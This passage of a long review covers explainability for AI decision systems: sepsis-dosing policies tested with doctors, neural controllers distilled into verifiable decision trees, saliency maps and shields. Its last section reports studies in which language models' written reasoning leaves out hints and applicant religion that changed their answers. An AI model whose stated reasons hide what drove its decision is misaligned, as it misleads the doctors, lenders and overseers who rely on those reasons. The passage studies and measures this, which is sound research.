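These differences are absolute values, so chance variation between doctors would also make them greater than zero. The AI dose had a statistically significant effect both with and without the explanation, and adding the explanation made no clear difference. Other doctors' doses had no statistically significant effect.

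Doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5, and those who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice more closely. Ratings were also a poor guide to behaviour in several of the studies on diagnosis. Some participants complained that the listed inputs made no physiological sense. This may be a fair criticism of the method, since an input's closeness to the average has little to do with its medical importance.

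The experiment measured how much advice changed the doctors' decisions, but it could not establish whether those decisions improved, because no correct dose was known. It also does not show that explanations of treatment are useless in general, because the explanation it tested contained very little information about the treatment.

### Unsafe advice at the bedside

The same research group then ran a more realistic test with a richer set of explanations. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor examined six patients, chose doses, saw the AI's advice on a large screen and could then change the doses. The researchers had written all the advice themselves. It was safe for four patients and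 a dangerous over- or underdose for the other two, such as a much higher vasopressor dose for someone with leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure.

The screen also displayed four explanations:

- a sentence on how far the recommended action's value exceeded that of the alternatives
- the predicted change in short-term mortality after a change of dose
- the five most important inputs
- the three past cases that had most influenced the training.

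The first two address the comparison with other doses and the later consequences, which the 2023 list had left out.

Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations from being carried out automatically, and 29% of the safe ones. The study's headline figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations also includes cases where doctors asked for a senior opinion. Festor and colleagues assume that a senior doctor would most likely have rejected the advice, which is plausible but untested. In a further test, the nurse tried to talk each doctor out of their decision on one unsafe recommendation, and two junior doctors switched from stopping it to accepting it.

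The explanations do not seem to have been what alerted doctors to the unsafe advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed data from the 19 doctors with usable eye-tracking recordings. Their eyes stopped on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones, but nearly all of the extra stops were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received 94 stops in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, a difference that the study was too small to test reliably. Doctors' ratings of the explanations also did not match how much they looked at them.

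A design flaw limits what the study can show about good explanations. For each patient, the researchers showed the same explanations with the safe and the unsafe dose. Nothing in the explanations was therefore specific to the unsafe dose, so doctors may have been right to spend little time on them.

Doctors could probably reject most of the unsafe doses because those doses were extreme. Advice that departs moderately from normal practice is harder to judge because it may be an error or an improvement. Habli and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma. If doctors work out their own answer first, the AI adds little, but if they accept its answer without understanding it, they have little control over a decision that others will hold them responsible for.

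### Showing doctors the alternatives

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* reports that explanations generally made 24 intensive-care clinicians more confident in an AI's sepsis advice, but that the clinicians often followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed another.

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied this with 228 American critical-care physicians and six difficult cases. Unlike the AI Clinician, their model finds the 100 most similar situations in past records, groups them by the treatment given, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. On past records, its policy scored better than the doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in some kinds of complex case, where doctors would most want help.

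Five sepsis experts rated every possible treatment without seeing the AI's advice, and the researchers counted the top-rated treatments as optimal. This is a substitute for a right answer, since the experts could all be wrong. The physicians saw one of three kinds of advice:

| Advice | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if physicians had always followed the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.1% | not applicable |
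| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. They also did better than physicians without advice, but this difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.077). When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a neighbouring treatment, for example the same amount of fluid with a different vasopressor plan, and these choices were optimal far more often than choices further from the recommendation. Sivaraman and colleagues think that disagreeing with a recommendation made physicians reconsider the case.

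Listing several good options did not help, although a doctor would seem to need alternatives to judge a dose. One participant found it frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence, but these may accurately describe a case in which two treatments have almost the same estimated value. The experiment varied how many options physicians saw, not the reasons they received, so explaining why one option is better than another might still be useful.

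### OVISS: one drug and one decision

A narrower policy is easier to explain. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, used reinforcement learning to decide when patients in septic shock should start vasopressin. Vasopressin is a second vasopressor that doctors may add when norepinephrine, the usual first choice, does not raise blood pressure enough. The policy has only two possible actions each hour, starting vasopressin or not starting it.

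The study, known as OVISS, covered 14,453 patients. The researchers trained the rule on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and compared it with doctors' decisions for 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals:

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median hours after the onset of shock | 5 | 4 |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg per kg per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
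| Median organ failure score at the start (0 to 24) | 9 | 7 |

Agreement with the rule was associated with lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91) after adjustment for recorded differences between patients.

The comparison in the table is a simple global explanation, from which a doctor can see that the rule starts the drug in many more patients and at an earlier stage of illness. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated SHAP values for the moment when the rule recommends vasopressin. The four most important inputs were the time since the onset of shock, the organ failure score, the norepinephrine dose and lactate, a blood measurement that tends to rise when organs lack oxygen. All four are medically sensible, but a doctor can't tell from the ranking at what values the recommendation would change, or what the rule predicts would happen if they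 waited another hour.

The researchers also tested three rules that a doctor could memorise, such as starting vasopressin when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 µg per kg per minute. Following these rules was associated with higher odds of death than the doctors' own decisions. This is weak evidence that the policy has to be complex, because the simple rules all wait for severe or prolonged shock, whereas the learned rule starts the drug early. Starting everyone on vasopressin after two hours showed no benefit either (odds ratio 1.10, 0.94 to 1.30), so the learned rule's result may not come only from treating nearly everyone early. A fairer comparison would search for the best short rule, as CORELS did for predicting rearrest, or distil the policy into a small tree, as researchers have done with learned controllers.

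### Objections to OVISS, and the missing trials

The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical appraisal for intensive-care doctors from May 2025, questions the reward. The program lost 20 points when a patient died and gained one for every hour of survival, plus points for improvements such as a lower organ failure score. If the other points are equal, a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies there after 44 hours, since 44 − 20 = 24. Few doctors or patients would consider those outcomes equally good, and the SHAP ranking doesn't show that the reward scores them equally.

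The findings also depend on the reward and other modelling choices. When Kalimouttou and colleagues gave every component of the reward equal weight, or used two-hour blocks instead of one-hour blocks, the results were no longer statistically significant. Reducing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 weakened the association with mortality to an odds ratio of 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11).

The Bottom Line also objects that the training method could choose actions that no doctor in the records had taken in a given state, without any penalty for the lack of evidence. Weighted importance sampling also gives little weight to cases where the rule and the doctors disagreed, which are probably the difficult ones. Among patients for whom both the rule and the doctors started vasopressin, the starting hour matched in only 14%.

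Unrecorded differences between patients could also explain the lower death rate. The data did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculate that a hidden factor would have to raise both the likelihood of following the rule and the risk of death by about 46% to account for the whole association, and a factor that strong is conceivable in intensive care. Patients treated in line with the rule also had less than half the odds of needing dialysis or similar treatment, although according to The Bottom Line, randomised trials of vasopressin had found no significant reduction in deaths and little benefit for the kidneys. The rule might select the right patients better than those trials did, or its true effect might be smaller than the association in the records.

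OVISS did not test its rule on new patients, and Kalimouttou and colleagues say that bedside use would first require randomised trials. The Bottom Line also supports a real-world evaluation, with a person checking each decision. In 2023, Nagendran and colleagues mentioned an ongoing prospective evaluation of the AI Clinician. In October 2026, Sivaraman and colleagues wrote that it remained unclear whether such systems would improve decisions in practice.

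## Learned controllers: turning a neural policy into a decision tree

A controller is a program that repeatedly reads a machine's measurements and decides what the machine should do next, such as how hard to brake. Reinforcement learning can train a neural network to do this. Learned controllers are much easier to test than sepsis policies, because researchers can run a controller in a simulator thousands of times and count the failures. But these tests cover only the situations that come up in the simulator. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) proposed replacing the network with a decision tree, because a program can check mathematically how a tree behaves in every situation within a given range.

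### How VIPER trains a tree

Their method, VIPER, needs a trained network and its action values (the total reward expected from each action). It works as follows:

1. Run the current controller and record the states it reaches. In the first round this is the network, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
2. Ask the network which action it would take in each of those states, and add the answers to the training data.
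3. Give each state s a weight equal to the cost of the worst possible mistake there:

   w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the value of the network's own choice, and min Q(s, a) is the value of the worst available action.
4. Draw a new training set in which states appear in proportion to their weights, and fit a tree to it.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds (80 in one experiment) and keep the best tree.

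Running the tree in step 1 matters because a tree never copies the network perfectly. A small steering error might take a car closer to the verge than the network ever drives, and a tree trained only on the network's own runs would have no examples of how to recover. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) later compared the two approaches on simple control tasks and simulated robots. Imitators trained only on the network's runs earned less reward.

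The weights are larger in states where a mistake could do more harm. On an empty road, two actions might have values of 10 and 9, which gives a weight of 1. At the edge of a cliff, the values might be 10 and −50, which gives a weight of 60. Getting one cliff-edge state right then counts as much as getting 60 empty-road states right, so the few questions in a small tree will mainly deal with cliffs. The weight is deliberately based on the worst action. If a third action at the cliff had a value of 9.9, choosing it would lower the value by only 0.1, but the weight would still be 60.

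The weights made the trees much smaller. VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (questions and end points together) to play the Atari game Pong perfectly, while the same procedure without weights needed 7,967.

### What Bastani and colleagues proved

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Reward of the tree | Reward of the network | Property proved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 (the maximum) | 250 | The paddle never misses, after a repair |
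| Moving a cart with a pole balanced on it | 3 | 200 (the maximum) | 200 | The pole stays up for the first ten steps |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 (the maximum) | 21 | How far five states can change without changing the action |
| Simulated running robot ("half-cheetah") | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | None |

The simplified Pong game has one paddle and a ball that bounces off the walls. Each leaf of the tree gives a fixed action, so linear equations describe the next state within the region of states that lead to that leaf. A solver can then search for a starting position from which the paddle fails to return the ball within 40 steps. If none exists, the same argument applies to every later bounce, so the paddle never misses.

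The first search found a losing position, although the tree had played perfectly in tests. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues tried two repairs, adding a question at the top of the tree and making the paddle slightly longer. With either repair, the solver proved in less than five seconds that no losing position remained. The original network did not miss from the position the solver had found, so converting it into a tree had apparently introduced the fault. They could not tell whether the network failed from other positions.

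The result for Atari Pong is much weaker. It shows that small changes in the measurements would not change the tree's action in five particular states, but not that the action is good. Proving that the tree never loses would have required a model of the game's physics, which the researchers did not have. The tree was still much faster to check than a neural network. Each state took under 3 seconds, while a tool for checking neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and ran out of time after an hour on the fifth.

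A controller can also earn perfect reward and still be faulty. In another version of the cart task, the controller only had to keep the pole from falling. Both the network and its tree always succeeded, but neither was stable in the engineering sense, which requires the pole to settle back to upright. Bastani and colleagues got a provably stable tree only by copying a conventional controller instead of the network, and the proof covered only starting positions very close to upright.

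All of these proofs are about the tree, so they cover the controller in use if engineers install the tree itself and the equations describe the machine correctly. If engineers instead keep the network and use the tree to explain it, the tree is only a surrogate, and nobody knows in advance where the two will differ, which is Rudin's objection to surrogates.

### Why fidelity and reward can disagree

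Bastani and colleagues prove that a tree with higher fidelity, meaning it chooses the same action as the network more often, can be a much worse controller. In a version of their example, a long corridor has a prize of 99 points behind a door near the left end and a prize of 98.5 at the right end. The best policy is to walk left and go through the door. Always walking left matches that policy everywhere except at the door, but misses the door and earns nothing, while always walking right differs from it almost everywhere and earns 98.5.

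Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, converted ten trained networks into trees with at most 1,024 end points. On most tasks the tree and the network earned similar rewards, but there were exceptions:

| Task | Average reward of the network | Average reward of the tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 488 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 149 | 233 |
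| Half-cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Two-legged walking robot | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The tree landed the spacecraft better than the network it had learned from, perhaps because a simpler model generalised better. This is a good reason to use the tree, but the tree is a poor guide to the network because it doesn't show why the network lands badly. The trees for the two robots, however, lost about half the reward, probably because 1,024 end points were too few for such complex movements.

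A decision tree can earn the same reward as the neural network it was distilled from and still behave differently. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a master's seminar project, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) trained a tree that, like the network, kept a simulated pendulum upright for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes. But the network applied force smoothly, while the tree kept switching rapidly between pushing one way and the other. The reward didn't reflect this difference because it counted only the steps for which the pendulum stayed up. On a real machine, such switching could wear out the motor.

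### Making the trees smaller

Decision trees remain the most common readable surrogate for a policy. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 34 works that fit such a surrogate, and half of them use trees. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents acting together. Much of the newer work aims for smaller trees, because even VIPER's can be too large to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that one can always list the rules behind an action, but that people cannot work through a deep tree themselves.

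One approach is to give the tree better inputs. An ordinary tree asks about one measurement at a time, but whether a leaning pendulum needs a push depends on both its angle and its speed. Al-Tamari and Kadour therefore added an input they call urgency:

urgency = angle + K × angular speed

With K = 0.5, a pendulum that leans by 0.1 and is falling further at a speed of 0.2 has an urgency of 0.2. If it is swinging back at the same speed, its urgency is 0. One test of urgency replaces a long series of tests of angle and speed, and the finished tree uses at most seven tests per decision.

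Another approach is to prune a finished tree. Ringer and Tokic count how often the controller uses each part of the tree, remove the least used parts, and run the controller again. They keep the change only if the reward has not fallen too far. For pole balancing, this reduced the tree to six end points without reducing the reward. In a version of the landing task with continuously adjustable engines, a tree with 32 end points earned an average reward of 206, compared with 237 for the original tree, which had 1,024.

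This test could remove the rules that matter most for safety. A rule that prevents a crash once in 10,000 flights is rarely used and hardly affects the average reward. The procedure would be safer if engineers also repeated a proof like the one for Pong after each cut.

A tree is not always the most readable option. Kohler and colleagues converted networks into about 40,000 small policies, including trees, linear formulas and tiny neural networks, and rewrote them as plain step-by-step programs. They used the time each program took to choose an action as a stand-in for the effort of following one decision, and the program's length as a stand-in for the effort of reading all of it. Trees did well on time because each decision uses only one path, but a small neural network could do better than a tree on length. The best compromise between reward and simplicity was a small network for the landing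 task and a tree for Pong. No human readers took part, so these results depend on how well the two measures represent human effort.

### A verified tree with 1,800 questions

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, applied the idea to teams of five simulated drones that move on a 20-by-20 grid, send each other short coded messages and try to reach three targets. They converted each drone's network into a tree that selects each action using at most 15 tests. The trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of cases. Much of this agreement came from 50 inputs the researchers had designed, such as the distance to the nearest target. With the drones' raw measurements, agreement was 78.2%.

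A program then calculated how likely various events would be if the trees controlled the drones. The trees met 16 of the 18 requirements, including all five for safety. For example, the calculated risk of a collision was 0.3%, against a limit of 1%. One of the two requirements they failed was to reach all targets within 200 steps at least half the time. The calculated probability of doing so was 43.8%.

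High fidelity is not enough to transfer these results to the networks. A disagreement rate of 2.1% means about four different choices per drone in an episode of 200 steps, and a single one could cause a crash. In the worst case, the guaranteed limit on the networks' collision risk is

0.003 + 200 × 0.021 = 4.2

or 420%, which is no limit at all. Farooq and Iqbal say this openly, and instead ran the networks through 10,000 simulated episodes. The networks collided in 0.2% of them and reached all targets in 48.2%. This is reassuring, but the evidence about the networks comes from the simulation and not from the proof.

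Even the result for the trees is not a strict guarantee, because the calculation uses estimates of how neighbouring drones behave. According to Farooq and Iqbal, the error could reach 0.08 percentage points for each pair of drones. A team of seven has 21 pairs, so the errors could add up to 1.68 points. That alone exceeds the 1% limit, although Farooq and Iqbal write that the total would stay well below it.

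A tree of this size can be verified, but people can read it only in parts. Each decision passes through at most 15 of its roughly 1,800 questions, so an investigator can find out why a drone turned left at a particular moment. Reading the whole tree at ten seconds per question would take five hours for one drone, and few people could remember enough of it to notice a contradiction. Limiting the tree to ten questions per decision lowered its fidelity to 91.2%.

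Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors look at extracts of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions. These extracts would help auditors investigate a known danger, but an unexpected fault may be somewhere else in the tree. Checking a few graphs of a large additive model has the same weakness. For the tree as a whole, auditors have to rely on the verification program and on having given it the right requirements.

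A language model can also translate a single path through the tree into ordinary sentences. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, tested this by asking 29 participants to watch agents in a simulated search-and-rescue task and predict the agents' next move. The participants did better with these explanations than with none, and about as well as with explanations by a human expert. However, they could not reliably tell which explanations contained false statements. The method starts from a tree that imitates the agent, so an explanation can describe the tree correctly and still be wrong about the agent.

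### Saliency maps for agents

Researchers have also applied saliency maps to game-playing agents. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers that used these maps. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three such claims by altering the positions of objects or the displayed score inside the game program. Unlike deleting pixels, this kept the pictures realistic.

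The first claim concerned Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Skilled players open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. One agent's map highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim there. But when the researchers moved the whole pattern of bricks sideways, the highlighting did not reliably move with the tunnel, so it depended on screen position as well as the tunnel. The map is therefore no longer evidence that the agent aims at the tunnel, but the agent may still do so, because the experiment did not measure where it sent the ball.

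The other two claims concerned Amidar, a maze game with enemies:

- **The score:** The map highlighted the displayed score, as if the agent used it as a guide. When the researchers replaced the score with random numbers, reset it or made it count down, the agent's results changed, often because it died early. The maps hardly changed.
- **The enemies:** Enemies seemed to light up when they came close, as if the agent had learned to watch for them. Measurements over 1,000 frames found little relation between distance and brightness, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on the maps.

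In the score experiment, the saliency map correctly suggested that the score mattered, which few people would have guessed. But it could not show how the agent used the score, or that some changes to the score would be more harmful than others. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to find ideas that experiments can then test, much as DeGrave and colleagues did with side markers on X-rays. Atrey and colleagues tested one type of agent on two games, so the maps might work better for other agents, but whoever makes a claim based on them would still have to test it.

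### Rewards, episodes and alternatives

Reward decomposition shows an agent's expected gain from an action, which neither a tree path nor a saliency map does. It splits the reward into parts and learns a separate action value for each. The invented example below is for a car approaching a slow lorry.

| Action | Progress | Comfort | Collisions | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brake | 6 | −1 | −1 | 4 |
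| Keep speed | 10 | 0 | −12 | −2 |
| Advantage of braking | −4 | −1 | +11 | +6 |

The car brakes because the predicted saving of 11 points in collision penalties outweighs the predicted loss of 5 points in progress and comfort. An engineer can see at once if comfort is outweighing safety. The method requires a reward with several parts, so it could have been applied to the rule for starting vasopressin, but not to the AI Clinician, whose only reward was for survival. Like the values of drug doses, these numbers are estimates and can be wrong.

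An episode summary shows people a few selected moments of an agent's behaviour. For example, a program could pick the ten moments from ten hours of simulated driving with the largest gap between the best and worst action values. VIPER uses the same gap as a weight. A viewer would see merges and near misses instead of empty roads. But if the agent doesn't recognise a danger, its action values will be similar at that moment, and the summary will leave out what the viewer most needs to see.

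A contrastive explanation compares the chosen action with an alternative, answering a question such as "why brake instead of keeping the same speed?" In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) produce such explanations for a shield, a separate program that blocks an agent's unsafe actions. The shield calculates the risk of each action from a model of the surroundings and blocks any action whose risk exceeds a set limit. The agent's network chooses among the rest.

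In their example, a car is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. The explanation has three levels:

1. The situation is critical, meaning that some actions are too risky, because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away.
2. Only braking is allowed, because the distance is less than 5 metres.
3. If the car kept its speed, it would be at position 5 after the next step, and even braking from there would end in a collision.

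The third level provides the contrast by following the alternative into later states. Splitting the explanation into levels also keeps each part small. For a simulated three-lane motorway, the shield was a table with 232,216 entries, and a single tree representing it had 555 nodes. The first-level tree had 57 nodes, and the second-level trees averaged about 45.

These explanations describe the shield exactly, but they don't cover how the network chooses among the permitted actions. A passenger could learn why the car isn't allowed to accelerate, but not why it changed lanes when staying put was equally safe. Rieder and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand the explanations.

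### From simulators to real machines

All the trees and shields described here controlled games or simulated machines. The closest to practical use were the shields for motorway driving and for keeping a taxiing aircraft on the centre line. These studies therefore provide no evidence that distilled trees control real vehicles, aircraft or industrial plants, or that operators of such machines benefit from the explanations.

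The method would be harder to apply to a real vehicle, because trees need meaningful inputs such as positions and speeds, and a camera supplies pixels. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues first reduced the screen to seven numbers. In a car, another neural network would probably have to do this, and a proof about the tree would not cover that network's errors, such as failing to detect a pedestrian. Having many inputs is also a problem. None of Kohler and colleagues' small policies could solve Seaquest, a submarine game whose state they described with 180 numbers.

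The proofs also depend on a model of how the machine moves, which may leave out wind or worn brakes. Farooq and Iqbal assume that the drones start at random positions, so their calculations don't cover a team that takes off close together. An operator could repeat the calculations for that case, but only if they anticipated it. Farooq and Iqbal also recommend monitoring the drones during flight.

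## Language models: whether stated reasons are the real ones

A heat map leaves a doctor to guess the reason for a diagnosis, but a language model (a neural network trained to continue text) can write out its reasons in sentences. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether written reasons help doctors diagnose more accurately. In the experiment, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans.

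The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to one of four groups. One group worked without AI. The other three received advice from OpenAI's GPT-4, each in a different form: a diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step written reasoning (a "chain of thought").

| | Bare diagnosis | Ranked list of five | Written reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
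| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first diagnosis on the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.8 to 11.8 | −4.0 to 9.0 | 5.3 to 19.2 |
| Share of wrong diagnoses that radiologists accepted | 25% to 31% | 63% to 80% | 30% |

Only written reasoning clearly improved on working without AI, and it also beat the bare diagnosis by 7.2 points (P = 0.04). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise wrong advice. The last row supports this when written reasoning is compared with the ranked list, but radiologists accepted wrong advice about as often with written reasoning as with a bare diagnosis. These rates also rest on few cases, since GPT-4 was wrong on only four of the 20 when it wrote out its reasoning. When its diagnosis was right, radiologists accepted it 90.8%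 of the time if the reasoning was correct and 94.0% if the reasoning contained errors, so they don't seem to have relied much on checking the steps.

Some of the benefit probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 got one more case right with written reasoning than with a bare diagnosis. If radiologists accept correct advice about 90% of the time, one extra correct diagnosis in 20 could raise their accuracy by up to 4.5 points. The researchers also compared the groups only on cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Written reasoning had no significant benefit in those cases (94.0% accuracy, against 89.6% with a bare diagnosis and 95.8% with the list). But this comparison drops many cases, and an analysis of all the cases that adjusted for whether the advice was correct still favoured written reasoning (P = 0.016).

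### The hint test

The experiment measured whether the reasoning was useful, which doesn't establish whether it was faithful. A language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so reasoning that comes before the answer can influence it. But the answer may also depend on something in the input that doesn't appear in the reasoning, or the model may produce the same answer whatever the reasoning contains.

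The usual test plants an influence and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it as follows:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. Count the model as influenced if its answer changes to the hinted one.
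4. Among the influenced answers, calculate the share whose reasoning acknowledges the hint.

If a hint changes 30 out of 100 answers and the reasoning mentions the hint in 21 of those 30, the model's acknowledgment rate is 21/30 = 70%.

Young traces the approach to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that hints such as suggested answers changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied it to reasoning models, which are trained to write long reasoning before answering. When hints influenced the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned them only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time.

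Young tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights on 498 questions, using six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and was not consistently higher for larger models. Models acknowledged a hint that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation 35.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% for a hint that came from unauthorised access to the answer key.

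These rates depend heavily on the details of the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, which probably made them easier to mention. Earlier, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reported 59% for R1, against 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

The measured rate also depends on what counts as acknowledging a hint. For the hint about the professor, Young's main method counted only reasoning that relied on the hint and gave a rate of 53.9%. A second method, which accepted a simple mention of the professor's opinion, gave 97.3%. Reasoning that mentions the professor but presents the answer as an independent conclusion would pass only the second method.

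A user who sees only the final answer is much less likely to learn about the hint. In a rougher keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in answers to ordinary questions, such as a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifying it differently each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

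### Medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. When a hint named a wrong option as the correct answer, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while the other two models' almost never did. A doctor reading an explanation that left out the hint would have seen a medical argument for an answer that came from the hint.

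It is not very surprising that the models followed the hint, because it explicitly identified the correct option. The study didn't test weaker cues, such as the words "probably pneumonia" in a doctor's note.

Afolabi and colleagues also asked each model to support its answer with up to five steps, each quoting a passage from the question. They then blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer, which the researchers think suggests that the steps were often not the real reasons.

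That inference is weaker than it looks because deleting one finding may not change the answer if others point to the same diagnosis, as with the two-sign patient. The researchers also found that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong. But each model had at most 14 wrong answers, and its answers to those questions were probably its least stable.

### Loans, jobs and legal judgments

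In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences that nobody had planted. They asked seven language models to decide on job candidates, loan applications and university admissions. Another language model read some of the applications and proposed features that might matter, such as an applicant's gender or the formality of the writing. The researchers then made pairs of applications that differed in one feature, and checked whether the decision changed and whether the feature appeared in the model's reasoning as a basis for it.

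Claude Sonnet 4 received two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It refused one, giving the debt-to-income ratio as the reason. It approved the other, which had the same ratio, on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it. Across 2,500 loan applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When changing the religion reversed the decision, the model's reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time.

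A lender who copied the model's reasons into an adverse action notice would therefore name the debt ratio and leave out religion. The 12.4% may understate how often the stated reasons include religion when it influenced the decision, because some decisions may have changed by chance, and omitting religion would then be correct. But chance is unlikely to explain the overall difference in approvals, which was highly statistically significant.

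Most effects in the study were between 2 and 6 percentage points. All the unmentioned effects of gender favoured women, and those of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned such characteristics far more often than the other models, sometimes to dismiss them as irrelevant. Comparing pairs of applications revealed these influences without access to the model's internals, so a lender or regulator could run the same test.

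The evidence from law is harder to interpret. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) asked models to name the legal authority behind a verdict, then changed the authority and kept the facts. For example, they asked whether a prisoner's treatment violated the right to private life, then whether it violated the ban on torture. In this comparison, six models changed their verdicts in 31% to 59% of cases. Merely rewording the question changed 14% to 23% of verdicts in the five models tested this way.

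Even a faithful model would sometimes keep the same verdict, because the same facts can violate both rights or neither. In another test, the researchers replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" but left the surrounding text alone, and at most 21.7% of the answers changed. This shows that the name had little influence. It doesn't show that the legal reasoning was false, because the surrounding text may have contained everything needed to choose the right answer.

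Language models also explain decisions made by other systems, and researchers can check those reasons exactly. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family refused public housing in the United States because it has too many assets and owns a suitable home, either of which is enough for a refusal. A model mentioned only the assets, so a family that reduced them and reapplied would be refused again. When the 20 models tested gave one complete reason for a refusal that had several, 37% of their explanations had this fault. The most advanced models usually avoided it, and asking for every reason helped the weaker ones.

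### When a task requires written reasoning

Some researchers think that a model's written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model can't do the task without it. A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each piece of text it produces, so it may have to split a long calculation into steps and write down the intermediate results. If a model can multiply two large numbers only by writing out the partial products, those products are part of how it gets the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Emmons and colleagues that distinguishes this kind of reasoning from rationalisation.

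There is some evidence that the task affects how much a model relies on its stated reasoning. Young describes a 2023 study in which Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. The answer depended on the reasoning much more for some tasks than for others. This fits the argument but doesn't establish that difficulty caused the variation. In Chua and Evans's comparison, models with reasoning training acknowledged hints more often, but the test did not vary how much reasoning the questions required.

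Arcuschin and colleagues reply that even necessary reasoning may leave out something that influenced the answer. A model might have to write down its calculation of a debt ratio, but religion could still influence whether it judges the ratio too high. On the loan task, they found the same number of unmentioned influences in a reasoning model and a related model without reasoning training. The argument from necessity therefore applies better to long calculations than to decisions that weigh a few facts about a person.

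### Looking inside the model

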